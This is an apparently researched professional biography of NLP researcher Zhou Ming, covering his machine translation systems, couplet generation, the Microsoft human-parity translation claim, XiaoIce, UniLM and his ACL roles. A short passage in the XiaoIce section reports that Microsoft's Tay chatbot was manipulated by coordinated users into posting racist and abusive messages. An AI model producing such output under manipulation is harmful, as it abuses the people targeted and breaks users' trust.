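# Zhou Ming: a professional biography

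## How did Zhou Ming come to machine translation, and what did he build before Microsoft?

Zhou Ming (周明) is a Chinese computer scientist who has worked since the 1980s on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse, translate and produce human language. According to the biographical note in Microsoft Research Asia's *How to Make a First Accomplishment in the NLP Field*, an advice article he wrote for students, he took a first degree in computer engineering at Chongqing University in 1985, then a master's (1988) and a doctorate (1991) in computer science at Harbin Institute of Technology. He then moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he was a postdoctoral researcher until 1993 and later an associate professor, and spent 1996 to 1999 on sabbatical at Kodensha, a Japanese software firm. In September 1999 he joined Microsoft's young research laboratory in Beijing,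 now Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA). He was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for NLP, in 2019. He led language research at MSRA until the end of 2020, according to Langboat, the company he now runs. Langboat dates from June 2021 and develops language models for businesses.

### Three ways to translate by machine

Machine translation has gone through three families of method during Zhou's working life, and he has worked in all of them.

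Rule-based machine translation relies on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. For example, the basic sense of the Chinese verb 打 (dǎ) is "hit", but it means "make a call" when its object is 电话 (telephone) and "play" when its object is 球 (ball). Someone has to write a dictionary entry that lists each sense and the condition on the object for it. Engineers can see exactly why such a system made a mistake and can fix it, but there are many entries and rules to write, and a new rule can interfere with old ones.

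Statistical machine translation doesn't need a hand-written condition. The program counts how often 打电话 is matched with "make a call" in a large collection of existing translations, and turns the counts into probabilities. In the classic version, given a Chinese sentence c, it searches for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(c|e) × P(e). P(c|e) is estimated from the translations and measures how well e accounts for the Chinese, while P(e) is estimated from English text alone and measures how much e looks like English. Both values are low for "hit the telephone".

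Neural machine translation replaces the counts with a single neural network that learns from pairs of sentences. One part, the encoder, turns the Chinese sentence into arrays of numbers. Another part, the decoder, uses them to produce the English one word or piece of a word at a time. Whatever the network has learned about the verb 打 is stored in millions of numerical weights, so there is no entry for it that an engineer could open and correct.

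Both of the systems that Zhou worked on before Microsoft, CEMT-I and J-Beijing, were rule-based.

### Harbin and CEMT-I

Harbin was an early centre for machine translation. *China's MT in the 1970s and the 1980s* (Dong, 2007), a memoir by one of the field's Chinese pioneers, describes a Russian-Chinese translation team formed at the Institute in 1977 under Wang Zhen of the Russian department and Wang Kaizhu of computer science. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), however, dates the founding of the two Wangs' centre to 1959. Li Sheng, who graduated from the Institute's computer course in 1965, began working on Chinese-English translation in 1985, according to the ACL's *Li Sheng receives 2015 Association for Computation Linguistics Lifetime Achievement Award*. Zhou finished at Chongqing that year and had his Harbin master's by 1988, so he must have arrived close to the start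 of Li's work. The ACL names him among the graduates of Li's group.

Most Chinese teams of the time translated from English, to help people read foreign technical literature. Translating from Chinese into English is harder because written Chinese has no spaces between words and mostly omits features that English requires, such as plurals, tenses and articles. A program has to find the words first and then supply English grammar that the Chinese doesn't directly indicate.

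Li's group began with the titles of technical papers, a sensible choice because a title is usually a single noun phrase with no tense to work out. Dong describes an earlier national project, in the mid-1970s, that also worked with titles, translating them from English into Chinese. Its teams prepared their systems on 10,000 paired titles and tested each system on 200 of those and 200 new ones.

*Dr. Ming Zhou*, Langboat's long CV of its founder, describes CEMT-I as a system of phrase structure rules with three stages, which parse the Chinese, transfer the structure and generate the English. These rules group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The following example uses a made-up title and simplified rules, and is not actual CEMT-I output. The title is 汉语句子的自动分析, word by word "Chinese-language sentence *de* automatic analyse", where *de* (的) is a particle that links a modifier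 to the noun after it.

1. **Parse.** The program looks up the string in its dictionary and cuts it into five words: 汉语 / 句子 / 的 / 自动 / 分析. The last of these can be a verb ("analyse") or a noun ("analysis"), and a rule picks the noun because of the words before it. Grammar rules then build upwards. "Chinese-language" and "sentence" form one noun phrase, "automatic" and "analysis" form another, and the pattern "A 的 B" joins them into a larger noun phrase with B as its head.
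2. **Transfer.** A rule matches the Chinese pattern "A 的 B" to the English pattern "B of A", so the two smaller phrases change places. The dictionary supplies English words.
3. **Generate.** 句子 could be one sentence or many. A rule chooses the plural, another leaves out the article, and the result is "Automatic Analysis of Chinese Sentences".

The transfer rule above fails even on a simple phrase like 重要的问题, which has the same "A 的 B" shape. The phrase means "important problem", but the rule would give "problem of important". So the rule needs a condition on what kind of word A is, and other titles will need more conditions.

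### Who made it, and was it the first?

Langboat's CV for Zhou makes the strongest claim, that he "created China's first Chinese-English machine translation system" in 1991 as his doctoral research. According to the ACL's account, which follows Li's speech accepting the 2015 award, Li's group developed CEMT-I, which in 1989 became the first machine translation system to pass the Chinese government's technical appraisal.

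CEMT-I passed an appraisal in 1989, so 1991 can only be the year of Zhou's doctorate. In 1989 he was between his master's and his doctorate, so he quite possibly did much of the work then and wrote it up later as a thesis. Langboat says he designed the rule system for all three stages. The ACL's account does not divide the work among members of the group, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this. Both accounts support that CEMT-I came out of Li's group while Zhou was a student there. He was plausibly its principal designer, but the evidence for that comes from his own company and from *周明*, a profile that calls him the system's developer, by Sinovation Ventures, the venture capital firm that incubated Langboat.

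"First" is harder to defend. The same Langboat CV elsewhere describes CEMT-I as "one of" China's earliest. Dong recalls that Feng Zhiwei, one of two young scholars whom a Beijing institute sent to Grenoble in 1978, came home in the early 1980s with a working system that translated Chinese into several languages, including English. One could exclude that system as French-built, but Wang Jin's (汪劲) doctoral thesis at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software is harder to exclude. In *以DG语法模型为基础的机器翻译系统的研究和实现* ("Research and implementation of a machine translation system based on the DG grammar model"), 汪 (1987) appended samples of real output from English to Chinese and Chinese to English, two years before the Harbin appraisal.

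The ACL describes CEMT-I as the first system to pass government appraisal, which these cases don't contradict. But its wording covers every language pair, which seems at odds with Transtar, an English-Chinese product that went on sale in 1988 and, by Dong's account, won a national science and technology award in 1989. The safest claim is that CEMT-I was the first *Chinese-English* system to pass government appraisal.

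### Tsinghua

At Tsinghua, Zhou worked with Huang Changning. Zhou told an interviewer in Synced's *Microsoft Research Asia* (2019) that when Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory, China had produced only one ACL paper, written by Huang's team.

His approach to grammar also changed here. *An Efficient Syntactic Tagging Tool for Corpora* (Zhou and Huang, 1994) presented a tool for marking up the grammar of Chinese text, and Zhou later cited the paper for the view that dependency grammar suits Chinese better than phrase structure grammar. Dependency grammar links each word directly to another and labels the relation between them, instead of grouping words into larger and larger phrases.

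His standard case was the "pivot" sentence. In the simple example 我请他吃饭 ("I invite him to eat"), 他 ("him") is both the object of "invite" and the subject of "eat". A phrase structure tree does not show this double role clearly. A dependency analysis attaches both "him" and "eat" to "invite", labeling "him" *pivot* and "eat" *pivot-complement*.

### J-Beijing

Kodensha, an Osaka firm, started with word processors for early personal computers. By the mid-1990s it sold translation software between Japanese and Korean (j-Seoul) and Japanese and English (j-London), and had a Chinese input program but no Chinese translator. Kodensha's *Company History* dates the release of j-Beijing, for Chinese and Japanese, to April 1998. A second version soon followed, and Kodensha's *Support Information* (1999) offered an update for it in August 1999.

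Zhou very probably joined Kodensha in 1996. In a footnote to *A Block-Based Robust Dependency Parser for Unrestricted Chinese Text* (Zhou 2000), written about a year after he left, he dates his stay to 1996–1999. Microsoft's biography agrees, and one of Langboat's two biographies also has him starting in 1996. The other, a CV, gives 1993, which looks like a slip, since that was the year his postdoctoral post ended. Kodensha's own history does not name him.

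Langboat calls J-Beijing the "market leader" in Japan, and Sinovation Ventures calls it Japan's most famous product of its kind. Neither gives a market share or a sales figure, so the "market leader" claim is unproved. Kodensha's own record is better evidence, though Kodensha is also an interested party. The company launched Japanese-Chinese web translation on the portal Excite in 2003 and supplied the same language pair to Yahoo! China in 2007. Kodensha's *Chinese translation software "J Beijing 7" is now on sale!* (2011) announced a seventh version at 47,250 to 89,250 yen, a price more suited to offices than to tourists. Kodensha (2018) was still advertising the line in a catalogue, which listed the National Diet Library's search service among the users of the company's translation technology. The firm did not announce a neural service for corporate customers until September 2020, in *We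 will launch "kode-AI Translation," an AI translation service for corporate customers* (2020), and the service was to start that October. J-Beijing was therefore a real commercial product that lasted at least twenty years and had some prominent customers, but it is not known how much of Zhou's 1998 engine remained in the later versions.

The engine is much better documented than CEMT-I, because Zhou presented its Chinese parser at a workshop in Hong Kong in October 2000. He complained that earlier Chinese parsers mostly had a few thousand words and tens or hundreds of rules, and that it was unclear whether they would work on real text. His parser had 220,000 words, 5,000 rules for parts of speech, over 1,000 for phrases and 300 for dependencies.

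Pure dependency grammar would have needed rules for an enormous number of word pairs, so he compromised. The parser first groups words into "blocks", such as noun phrases or time expressions, and then works out the dependencies between them.

The program first cuts the text into words by looking for the longest dictionary matches from both directions, then determines each word's part of speech. A Chinese verb keeps the same form whether it serves as predicate, subject or object, and grammarians still called it a verb in all these positions. A parser that follows them needs one rule by which noun plus verb makes a noun phrase and another by which noun plus verb makes a sentence, with little basis for choosing between them. Zhou's tagging rules depart from the textbooks by relabeling the verb as a noun wherever it functions as one.

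Next, the parser finds blocks of eleven kinds using an augmented transition network, a grammar laid out as a chart of states in which the program checks conditions before moving from one state to the next. It picks one block as the predicate and ties the others to it, directly or through a second verb, using 17 possible relations such as subject, direct object and topic. Each tie is a triple of governor, dependant and relation, and the parser doesn't try to build a tree for the whole sentence. The algorithm can handle up to seven candidates for the predicate and splits any sentence with more. Finally, it repeats the procedure inside the larger blocks.

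The design had two practical advantages. The dependency parser skipped any stretch it could not analyse, so one ungrammatical phrase did not stop it from analysing the rest of the sentence. The words of a Chinese block also usually stay together in Japanese, which helps a translation program that has to move the verb from the middle of the sentence to the end.

Zhou tested the parser on two sets of text. It reached 90.4% precision on 1,842 sentences from a Singapore primary school textbook, which averaged about seven words, and 67.7% on 1,400 sentences from the *People's Daily*, which averaged between fourteen and fifteen. He did not define precision or test a rival parser on the same sentences. The scores measure parsing, so they do not show how good J-Beijing's Japanese was. But precision was much lower on the newspaper, and J-Beijing's business customers presumably had documents closer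 to the newspaper than to the textbook.

Zhou attributed the parser's errors to wrongly divided words, unknown names, compound nouns too numerous for any dictionary, and strings of verb, adjective and noun that could be grouped in two ways. He thanked Kodensha's staff for testing the parser and improving the dictionary, but more of that work would not have fixed all of these problems. He had written the 5,000 tagging rules by hand because he could find no Chinese corpus with the labels he needed, and he thought that hand-written rules were now limiting precision. By then he was at Microsoft, and he planned to try statistical methods or some hybrid next.

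## What did his group at Microsoft Research Asia produce?

Soon after joining Microsoft in 1999, Zhou took charge of the Beijing laboratory's NLP group, according to Synced's *Zhou Ming, Assistant Director of Microsoft Research Asia NLP Resigns*. When he left 21 years later, he recalled that he had come from Tsinghua hoping to build a first-rate NLP group with his Microsoft colleagues and to help bring research in China and the rest of Asia up to world standard.

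He also became 副院长 (*fù yuànzhǎng*), or deputy head, of the laboratory. Langboat translates the title as "vice president of Microsoft Research Asia", which is easy to misread as a corporate vice-presidency of Microsoft, a senior executive post in the parent company. The investor Sinovation Ventures uses the less confusing "Assistant Managing Director" in its English profile, *Ming Zhou*. None of these accounts gives the date of his promotion.

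According to Langboat, in 2001 the group built a statistical input method for typing Chinese and Japanese in Windows, and in 2010 it built Engkoo, a bilingual search and language-learning tool that Bing released in 2012. The group also supplied methods to Microsoft Translator over many years.

### Couplets

A Chinese couplet is a pair of lines in which each word of the second line answers the word in the same place in the first. In the traditional game, one person offers a first line and another has to complete it. For example:

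| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 海 sea | 阔 wide | 凭 allow | 鱼 fish | 跃 jump |
| Second line | 天 sky | 高 high | 任 permit | 鸟 bird | 飞 fly |

Langboat dates Zhou's couplet system to 2005. *Generating Chinese Couplets using a Statistical MT Approach* (Jiang and Zhou, 2008) describes how it worked. The first author, Long Jiang, was Zhou's colleague at the laboratory.

They treated the second line of a couplet as a translation of the first. A program can count how often 天 ("sky") appears opposite 海 ("sea") in the second lines of old couplets, just as a statistical translation program counts how often 电话 is matched with "telephone". The task is simpler than translation in one respect, because the program never has to add, drop or reorder anything.

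The program first divides the given line into chunks of up to four characters and looks up possible answers to each. If f is a chunk of the first line and s a possible answer, it estimates

p(f|s) = count(f, s) / count(s),

where count(f, s) is the number of times the two chunks face each other in the training couplets, and count(s) is the number of times s faces anything at all. This is one of five scores. The others are the reverse probability p(s|f), character-by-character versions of both, and a language model that measures how much the new line resembles classical verse. The program adds up the logarithms of the five scores, each multiplied by a weight, and keeps the lines with the highest totals.

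Jiang and Zhou had no large collection of couplets to draw counts from, so they gathered 670,000 from websites and forums. They added 300,000 pairs of lines from poems, because some lines, such as the middle ones of an eight-line Tang poem, nearly follow the rules of a couplet.

Filters then remove candidates that break the rules. The second line must end with a level-tone character, and if the first line repeats a character, the second must repeat one in the same positions. Some first lines also contain a character together with its components, such as 好 (good) with 女 (daughter) and 子 (son). The second line must then do the same in the same positions, for example with 鲜 (delicious), 鱼 (fish) and 羊 (mutton).

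Finally, a ranking model reorders the remaining candidates. The translation step gives "sky high permit dog bark" about the same score as "sky high permit bird fly" because its score is based mostly on short sequences of words. The ranking model also measures whether words anywhere in the line tend to occur together, so it ranks the second line higher, since "sky" is more closely associated with "bird" and "fly" than with "dog" and "bark".

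Jiang and Zhou tested the system on 100 first lines that people had typed into its public website. The system's first choice was acceptable for 21 of them, and at least one of its ten best was acceptable for 73. The second figure matters more for the website, which showed users ten candidates and let them choose or edit. Jiang and Zhou remarked that people can't do the task well in five minutes either, but they didn't test any people. Names, split characters and repetition caused more than half of the 27 failures. One first line, 近世进士尽是近视 ("modern scholars are all myopic"), consists of the sound *jìnshì* four times, and a system of this kind probably couldn't have found any reply to it.

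The two researchers knew of no earlier work on the problem, which partly supports Langboat's claim that this was the first system of its kind. Zhou, Jiang and He (2009) extended the method to four-line classical poems. A separate model generated the first line from a few keywords, and the translation model then generated the other three one by one.

### The claim of human parity

Langboat says that the group began to move from statistical to neural machine translation after 2012. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Zhou is last of the 24 authors because all the names after the first are in alphabetical order, so his position does not indicate his role, although last place marks the senior researcher in many laboratories. Langboat credits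 the result jointly to his team and other Microsoft teams.

The system combined several training methods. In one, a network translated a Chinese sentence into English and a second network translated it back. The first network's reward depended on how well the second recovered the original sentence, so the networks could learn from untranslated Chinese text. Another method added a second decoder that revised the first decoder's draft. The version that did best in the human evaluation chose among the outputs of nine separately trained systems.

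The test material came from the news task of the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. These were the average scores in the main comparison:

| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
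| Microsoft's best combined system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, made for the study | 68.5 |
| Google's output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| The competition's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between human and machine scores, and 69.0 against 68.5 meets that definition. The definition is weak because a test can miss a real difference. They repeated the experiment on three other samples of sentences. Although none of the gaps was significant on its own, the new human translation scored higher than every Microsoft system in all three samples once they had adjusted the scores for strict and lenient raters.

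They warned that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects and published their translations and ratings, which two groups of outside researchers had re-examined by August.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators to choose between the human version and Microsoft's. When the translators compared single sentences for accuracy, they showed no significant preference. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of the 178 judgements that were not ties, a statistically significant majority. In one article about an app called 微信挪车, the human translator used "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system translated the name variously as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who sees only one sentence can't notice this inconsistency. When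 the translators judged the English by itself, they preferred the human version even in single sentences.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is probably easier to translate again. Toral and colleagues asked five people to rank translations with the neighbouring sentences in view. The human translation ranked significantly higher on text originally in Chinese. Microsoft's system ranked slightly higher on text originally in English, but the difference was not significant.

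The results also depended on who rated the translations. For text originally in Chinese, the two professional translators clearly favoured the human version, but three bilingual researchers without translation training did not rank it significantly higher. Because there were only five raters, Microsoft's own crowd ratings are stronger evidence against its claim. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed only the crowd ratings for text originally in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better.

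So the system reached parity on isolated sentences, many of them the easier kind, but fell short of professional translators on Chinese news articles. It was still a large advance, and it finished far ahead of Google Translate in Toral's rankings. Machine translation has improved a great deal since. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used whole documents in their original language and found human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, though the 15 did not include Chinese to English.

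### XiaoIce and Tay

XiaoIce (小冰, "Little Ice") is a chatbot that Microsoft designed for companionship and casual conversation. The main technical account is *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), by Li Zhou and three colleagues. Li Zhou is a different person from Zhou Ming, who was not an author. The paper dates the launch to May 2014. Langboat gives 2015, which must be an error.

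Langboat says that Zhou's group first developed an engine that retrieves replies and then a neural one that generates them, and that XiaoIce used both. The 2018 description also includes both engines. The retrieval engine searches a store of past exchanges for messages like the user's and takes up to 400 of the replies as candidates. The store began with conversations from the internet, but by 2018 it held over 30 billion pairs from XiaoIce's own chats, and 70% of its replies came from those chats. The neural engine writes up to 20 new candidates word by word, guided by numerical profiles of the user and of XiaoIce's persona. These profiles help keep its answers consistent, for example when it gives its age. A third source adds sentences from lectures and news. A ranking program scores all the candidates, and XiaoIce picks one at random from those above a threshold.

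Li Zhou and colleagues compared the first two engines on about 4,000 conversations. Human judges gave each reply 0 if it would probably end the conversation, 1 if it was acceptable and 2 if it would encourage the user to go on. Retrieval alone averaged 0.87, the neural engine alone 0.40 and the combination 1.09. Judges gave 0 to two-thirds of the replies from the neural engine alone, but it could still offer a reply on subjects for which the store had no good one.

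According to Langboat, the retrieval engine raised the length of a natural conversation from 4.3 turns to 21. The second number is believable, since Li Zhou and colleagues report an average of 23 turns per session over months of use. It is much less clear that the engine caused the whole rise, because XiaoIce also acquired more than 230 skills, such as recommending films and telling stories, and its stock of conversations kept growing. In the one live comparison that Li Zhou and colleagues describe for these engines, adding the neural engine and the lecture and news sentences to basic retrieval lengthened conversations by half a turn. That test didn't measure what retrieval itself contributed, so crediting it with 17 extra turns would require a direct test, and longer conversations are not necessarily better.

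Synced credits Zhou's team with two more chatbots, Rinna in Japan and Tay in the United States. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked. Langboat mentions only an English version of XiaoIce in the United States, which could mean Tay or its successor, Zo. The group may well have supplied technology for Tay, but Synced gives no details, and supplying it would not make the group responsible for the Twitter account's safeguards.

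### UniLM

By 2019 there were two leading kinds of pre-trained language model, a network trained first on a large amount of text and then adapted to particular tasks. Google's BERT used the words on both sides of a gap, which suited it to analysing text but made it awkward for writing. OpenAI's GPT processed text from left to right and could write, but it could not use the words that came after the one it was processing. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes UniLM, a single network trained to work in both ways.

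Zhou is eighth of nine authors on the UniLM paper. The first four share equal credit, and one of them, Furu Wei, is the contact person. Langboat describes UniLM as "led by him", which is fair if it means that Zhou headed the group, but the author list suggests that others did most of the hands-on work.

UniLM is a Transformer, a network that represents each word by a weighted average of information from other words. The calculation is

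A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V.

QKᵀ/√d gives a score for how relevant each word is to every other word (d is a constant that keeps the scores in a manageable range). Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and V holds the information to be averaged. M is the mask, a grid of numbers added to the scores. Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged, while adding −∞ makes the word's weight zero, so the network can't use that word.

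With zeros everywhere, the network reads in both directions, like BERT. With −∞ for every later word, it reads and writes from left to right, like GPT. The third mask is for turning one text into another. Suppose the source is "shares tumbled" and the target is "stocks fall". Leaving out the special markers around each text, the mask is:

| Word being processed | shares | tumbled | stocks | fall |
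|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shares** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **tumbled** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **stocks** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **fall** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two source words can use each other but not the target. "Stocks" can use the whole source but not "fall", which comes later, and "fall" can use everything. During training the program usually blanks out a word that the network has to predict, so the network can't copy it. The network uses the same weights with every mask. Training used the two-way mask a third of the time and the source-to-target mask another third, and split the rest equally between left-to-right and right-to-left reading.

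On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, UniLM was about level with BERT. On SQuAD 2.0, where a system finds the answer to a question in a passage or recognises that there isn't one, it scored 83.4 out of 100 to BERT's 81.8. Its gains were larger on tasks that involved writing. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, UniLM scored 82.5 when it had to compose its answers, compared with 45.4 for the best earlier system that did so. On news summaries, scored by their overlap with human ones, it reached 40.51, and the previous best for a system that rewrites the text was 38.47.

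Some of UniLM's advantage over BERT may come from extra training rather than from its masks, because UniLM started from BERT's finished weights and trained for another 770,000 steps. Dong and colleagues postponed the experiments that could separate the two effects.

*UniLMv2* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), which Zhou also co-authored, changed the training so that the network learned to fill single gaps and write out longer missing stretches at the same time. According to Langboat, Microsoft also extended the approach to images, speech and page layout. Researchers elsewhere were pursuing the same goal by other means. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), a survey, describes UniLM alongside work by Raffel and colleagues, who recast every task as turning one text into another. It has since become normal to use a single network for both understanding and writing text. However,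 most large language models since then have used only the left-to-right mask instead of UniLM's mixture, and they handle questions of understanding by writing out the answer.

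## What offices and honours has he held, and what do they show?

Zhou joined Microsoft in 1999 hoping to build a top NLP group and to help raise NLP research in China and Asia to world level. When he left in December 2020, he wrote, "Now it seems that these two goals have been achieved," in Synced's translation.

Most of his offices relate to the second wish. Chinese research did rise. Zhou remembered only one Chinese ACL paper from before the Beijing laboratory opened. Twenty years later the NLP researcher Marek Rei, who counts papers at the main conferences each year, put Tsinghua and Peking universities among the most productive institutions in the field and noted that both were rising steeply (*ML and NLP Publications in 2018*, Rei, 2019). Thousands of people contributed to that growth, so it is more useful to ask which parts of it Zhou worked on.

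### The ACL

ACL members elected Zhou vice-president-elect in 2016, for a term beginning on 1 January 2017, as the society's secretary announced in *ACL 2016 Election Results* (Zhao, 2016). The vote also meant he would become president, because ACL officers move up one place a year, from vice-president-elect to vice-president, president and past president. The ACL's *2019Q3 Reports* (2019) list him as president for 2019. Sinovation Ventures calls him a former chair of "ACL China", which understates his role, since he headed the whole international society.

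The presidents from 2016 to 2021 worked in turn in India, Sweden, the United States, China, Germany and the United States. This looks like a rotation between Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Americas, so Zhou probably stood in a year when it was his region's turn, though he still had to win the vote. As of July 2018, Haifeng Wang, president in 2013, was the only Chinese national to have held the post, according to *Baidu's Haifeng Wang Will Chair New ACL Asia-Pacific Chapter* (Chen, 2018). That would make Zhou the second. Both men are alumni of Harbin's machine translation laboratory. A third president from China, Chengqing Zong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, served in 2025, according to Academia Europaea's *Chengqing Zong*.

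During Zhou's year the ACL passed 5,000 members, gave its first Distinguished Service Award and created the post of publicity director, according to its *Newsletter 2019*. These were the work of a committee of 13, and it isn't clear which, if any, were Zhou's idea.

Langboat calls Zhou "the major contributor" to the launch of the ACL's Asia-Pacific chapter (AACL). The ACL already had chapters for Europe and North America, which Chen dates to 1982 and 1999, but none for Asia. Hearst (2018), then the ACL's president, announced the chapter on 18 July 2018. It was to serve members in 57 countries and territories, run conferences and recruit members in the region.

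Wang became its founding chair. The treasurer and the three ordinary board members came from Korea, Japan, Singapore and Australia, according to the AACL's report in the *2018Q3 Reports* (2018). Zhou's position was in the parent society, where the ACL secretary's report for the same quarter lists him as vice-president. He had sat on its executive committee for the eighteen months before the launch and was next in line to lead it, so he could well have been a major contributor to getting the chapter approved. However, only Langboat calls him *the* major contributor. Hearst did not credit any one person, and Wang has at least as good a claim as Zhou to be singled out for the launch.

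### Building up the field in China

Zhou's work inside China began earlier and is probably more important to the second wish, though most of the detail comes from Langboat. He headed CCF-NLP from 2015 to 2019. In 2020 the China Computer Federation (CCF), which has more than 100,000 members, elected him a vice-president. In that post he worked on ties between universities and companies, and set up a summit for start-ups at the federation's national conference.

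Langboat calls CCF-NLP "the major NLP association in China". It seems to be the federation's technical committee for NLP. In its list of regional societies, the AACL lists that committee separately from the Chinese Information Processing Society of China, a national body. Zhou has also sat on that society's steering committee.

Langboat credits Zhou with an important part in founding the committee's conference, NLPCC (Natural Language Processing and Chinese Computing). This fits the posts he held there. He chaired the programme committee at the first conference, in 2012, and was general chair in 2013. NLPCC made English its official language. This has a drawback for a Chinese conference largely about Chinese text, but it lets foreign researchers read the papers and gives Chinese students practice in writing for the ACL. Zhou also helped start a yearly workshop between Chinese and Japanese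 researchers.

For more than ten years Zhou directed two laboratories that Microsoft shared with universities, one with Tsinghua on media and networks and one with Harbin on NLP. They gave Microsoft, which had money, data and computers but could not award degrees, a way to work with students. The Harbin connection shows in his publications. Harbin's Bing Qin and Xiaocheng Feng, for example, co-wrote the 2020 paper on CodeBERT, a pre-trained model for programming languages and English, with Zhou and his Microsoft colleagues.

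He could take doctoral students because Harbin, Tianjin, Nankai, Beihang and the University of Science and Technology of China appointed him as a supervisor. Langboat counts 20 doctoral students over 20 years, and 500 interns from more than 30 universities in seven countries. That rate of doctoral students is normal for a professor but high for someone working full-time at a company. The intern figure covers his whole group, which trained about 25 a year, so Zhou can't have supervised them all closely.

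Langboat names none of these people, but some are easy to trace. As a doctoral student at Harbin, Duyu Tang wrote a paper with Zhou's group on detecting sentiment in tweets. He later joined the laboratory as a researcher and co-wrote many of its 2020 and 2021 papers with Zhou. Daya Guo, a doctoral student at Sun Yat-sen University, interned at the laboratory and was the first author of GraphCodeBERT (2021), a successor to CodeBERT. He later became a core contributor to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

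### Honours

Five awards come up regularly in accounts of Zhou's career. Three went to him and two to systems that his group built.

| Year | Honour | Awarded by | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Asian Innovation Award | *The Wall Street Journal* | Engkoo |
| 2019 | Internet Leading Technology Award | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | UniLM |
| 2020 | Fellow | China Computer Federation | Zhou |
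| 2021 | Fellow | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | Zhou |
| 2023 | Fellow | Association for Computational Linguistics | Zhou |

Engkoo was the group's language-learning tool, and UniLM was its unified language model. Zhou was one of nine authors on the UniLM paper, so that prize was not his alone.

Langboat mentions the two Chinese fellowships without giving reasons for them. The ACL chose Zhou as one of its five fellows in 2023, and *ACL Fellows 2023* (Zhao, 2023) cites him for machine translation, language learning and text generation, and for "the growth of NLP community in China and Asia". The last part is the best outside evidence that he acted on his second wish, since it comes from the profession's main international society and not from a company with an interest in his reputation.

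The ACL's citation names three areas of contribution, which are the first three of the five that Langboat lists. It omits chatbots and pre-trained models, the two closest to Langboat's present business. The ACL has also honoured another fellow for the growth of NLP in China. In 2019 it elected Hang Li partly for "enabling the growth and commercialization of NLP in China".

Langboat says that Zhou served from 2020 to 2022 on the ACL's nominating committee, which picks the fellows. This was routine, because three past presidents always sit on the committee. His term ended before the year he was elected a fellow himself.

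### Was he the most published author in the field?

Langboat also claims that Zhou published more machine learning and NLP papers than anyone else between 2012 and 2020, and cites Rei's count for 2020. Rei's earlier editions show Zhou approaching the top of the ranking. The first, *Analysing NLP publication patterns* (Rei, 2016), covered six conferences. *ML/NLP Publications in 2017* (Rei, 2018) and the 2018 edition followed.

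| Period | Most papers | Zhou's place |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to mid-2016 | Chris Dyer (50) | 10th |
| 2012–2017 | Chris Dyer | outside the top three |
| 2012–2018 | Chris Dyer (97) | 2nd |

In 2018, Zhou tied for first place with 22 papers. Some of his jump that year may be because Rei began counting papers from AAAI, a large general AI conference where Zhou's group often published.

By 2020 Zhou had probably passed Dyer in number of papers at the venues that Rei used in 2018, which are the best known in the field but far from all of it. Dyer had slowed down in 2017, while Zhou had not. dblp, a large index of computer science papers, lists 27 papers at those venues for 2020 under *Ming Zhou 0001*, excluding tutorials and the secondary "Findings" volumes.

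The bigger difficulty is that Rei gives each author one full point per paper, however many authors it has. One of the 27 papers, on a set of multilingual tests called XGLUE, has 24 authors, and each gets the same credit as someone who wrote a paper alone. Splitting one point equally among each paper's authors would reduce Zhou's total for 2020 from 27 to about 4.6. Equal shares aren't right either, since some authors do far more than others. The order of names gives a rough idea of who did what. Zhou is listed first on none of the 27 papers and last, usually the senior researcher's place, on 19.

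Rei makes the same point about the lists in general. They consist mostly of group leaders, while first authors usually build the system, run the experiments and write much of the paper. (The leading first author of 2018 was Yi Tay, a doctoral student in Singapore, with ten papers.) Rei also thinks the field should not reward quantity. So the ranking is decent evidence that Zhou achieved his first wish, a large and productive group whose papers got past reviewers at the most selective conferences. It can't show how good the papers were or how much of each was his.

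Citation counts are a slightly better indicator of influence, but they also credit the leader with the group's work. Langboat reports almost 33,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 101, meaning that 101 of his papers have at least 101 citations each. NLPExplorer, an automatic index of the ACL's paper archive, lists only 1,053 citations for 200 papers under his name, probably because it counts citations from a much smaller set of papers. Both totals are hard to interpret without knowing how the databases were compiled.

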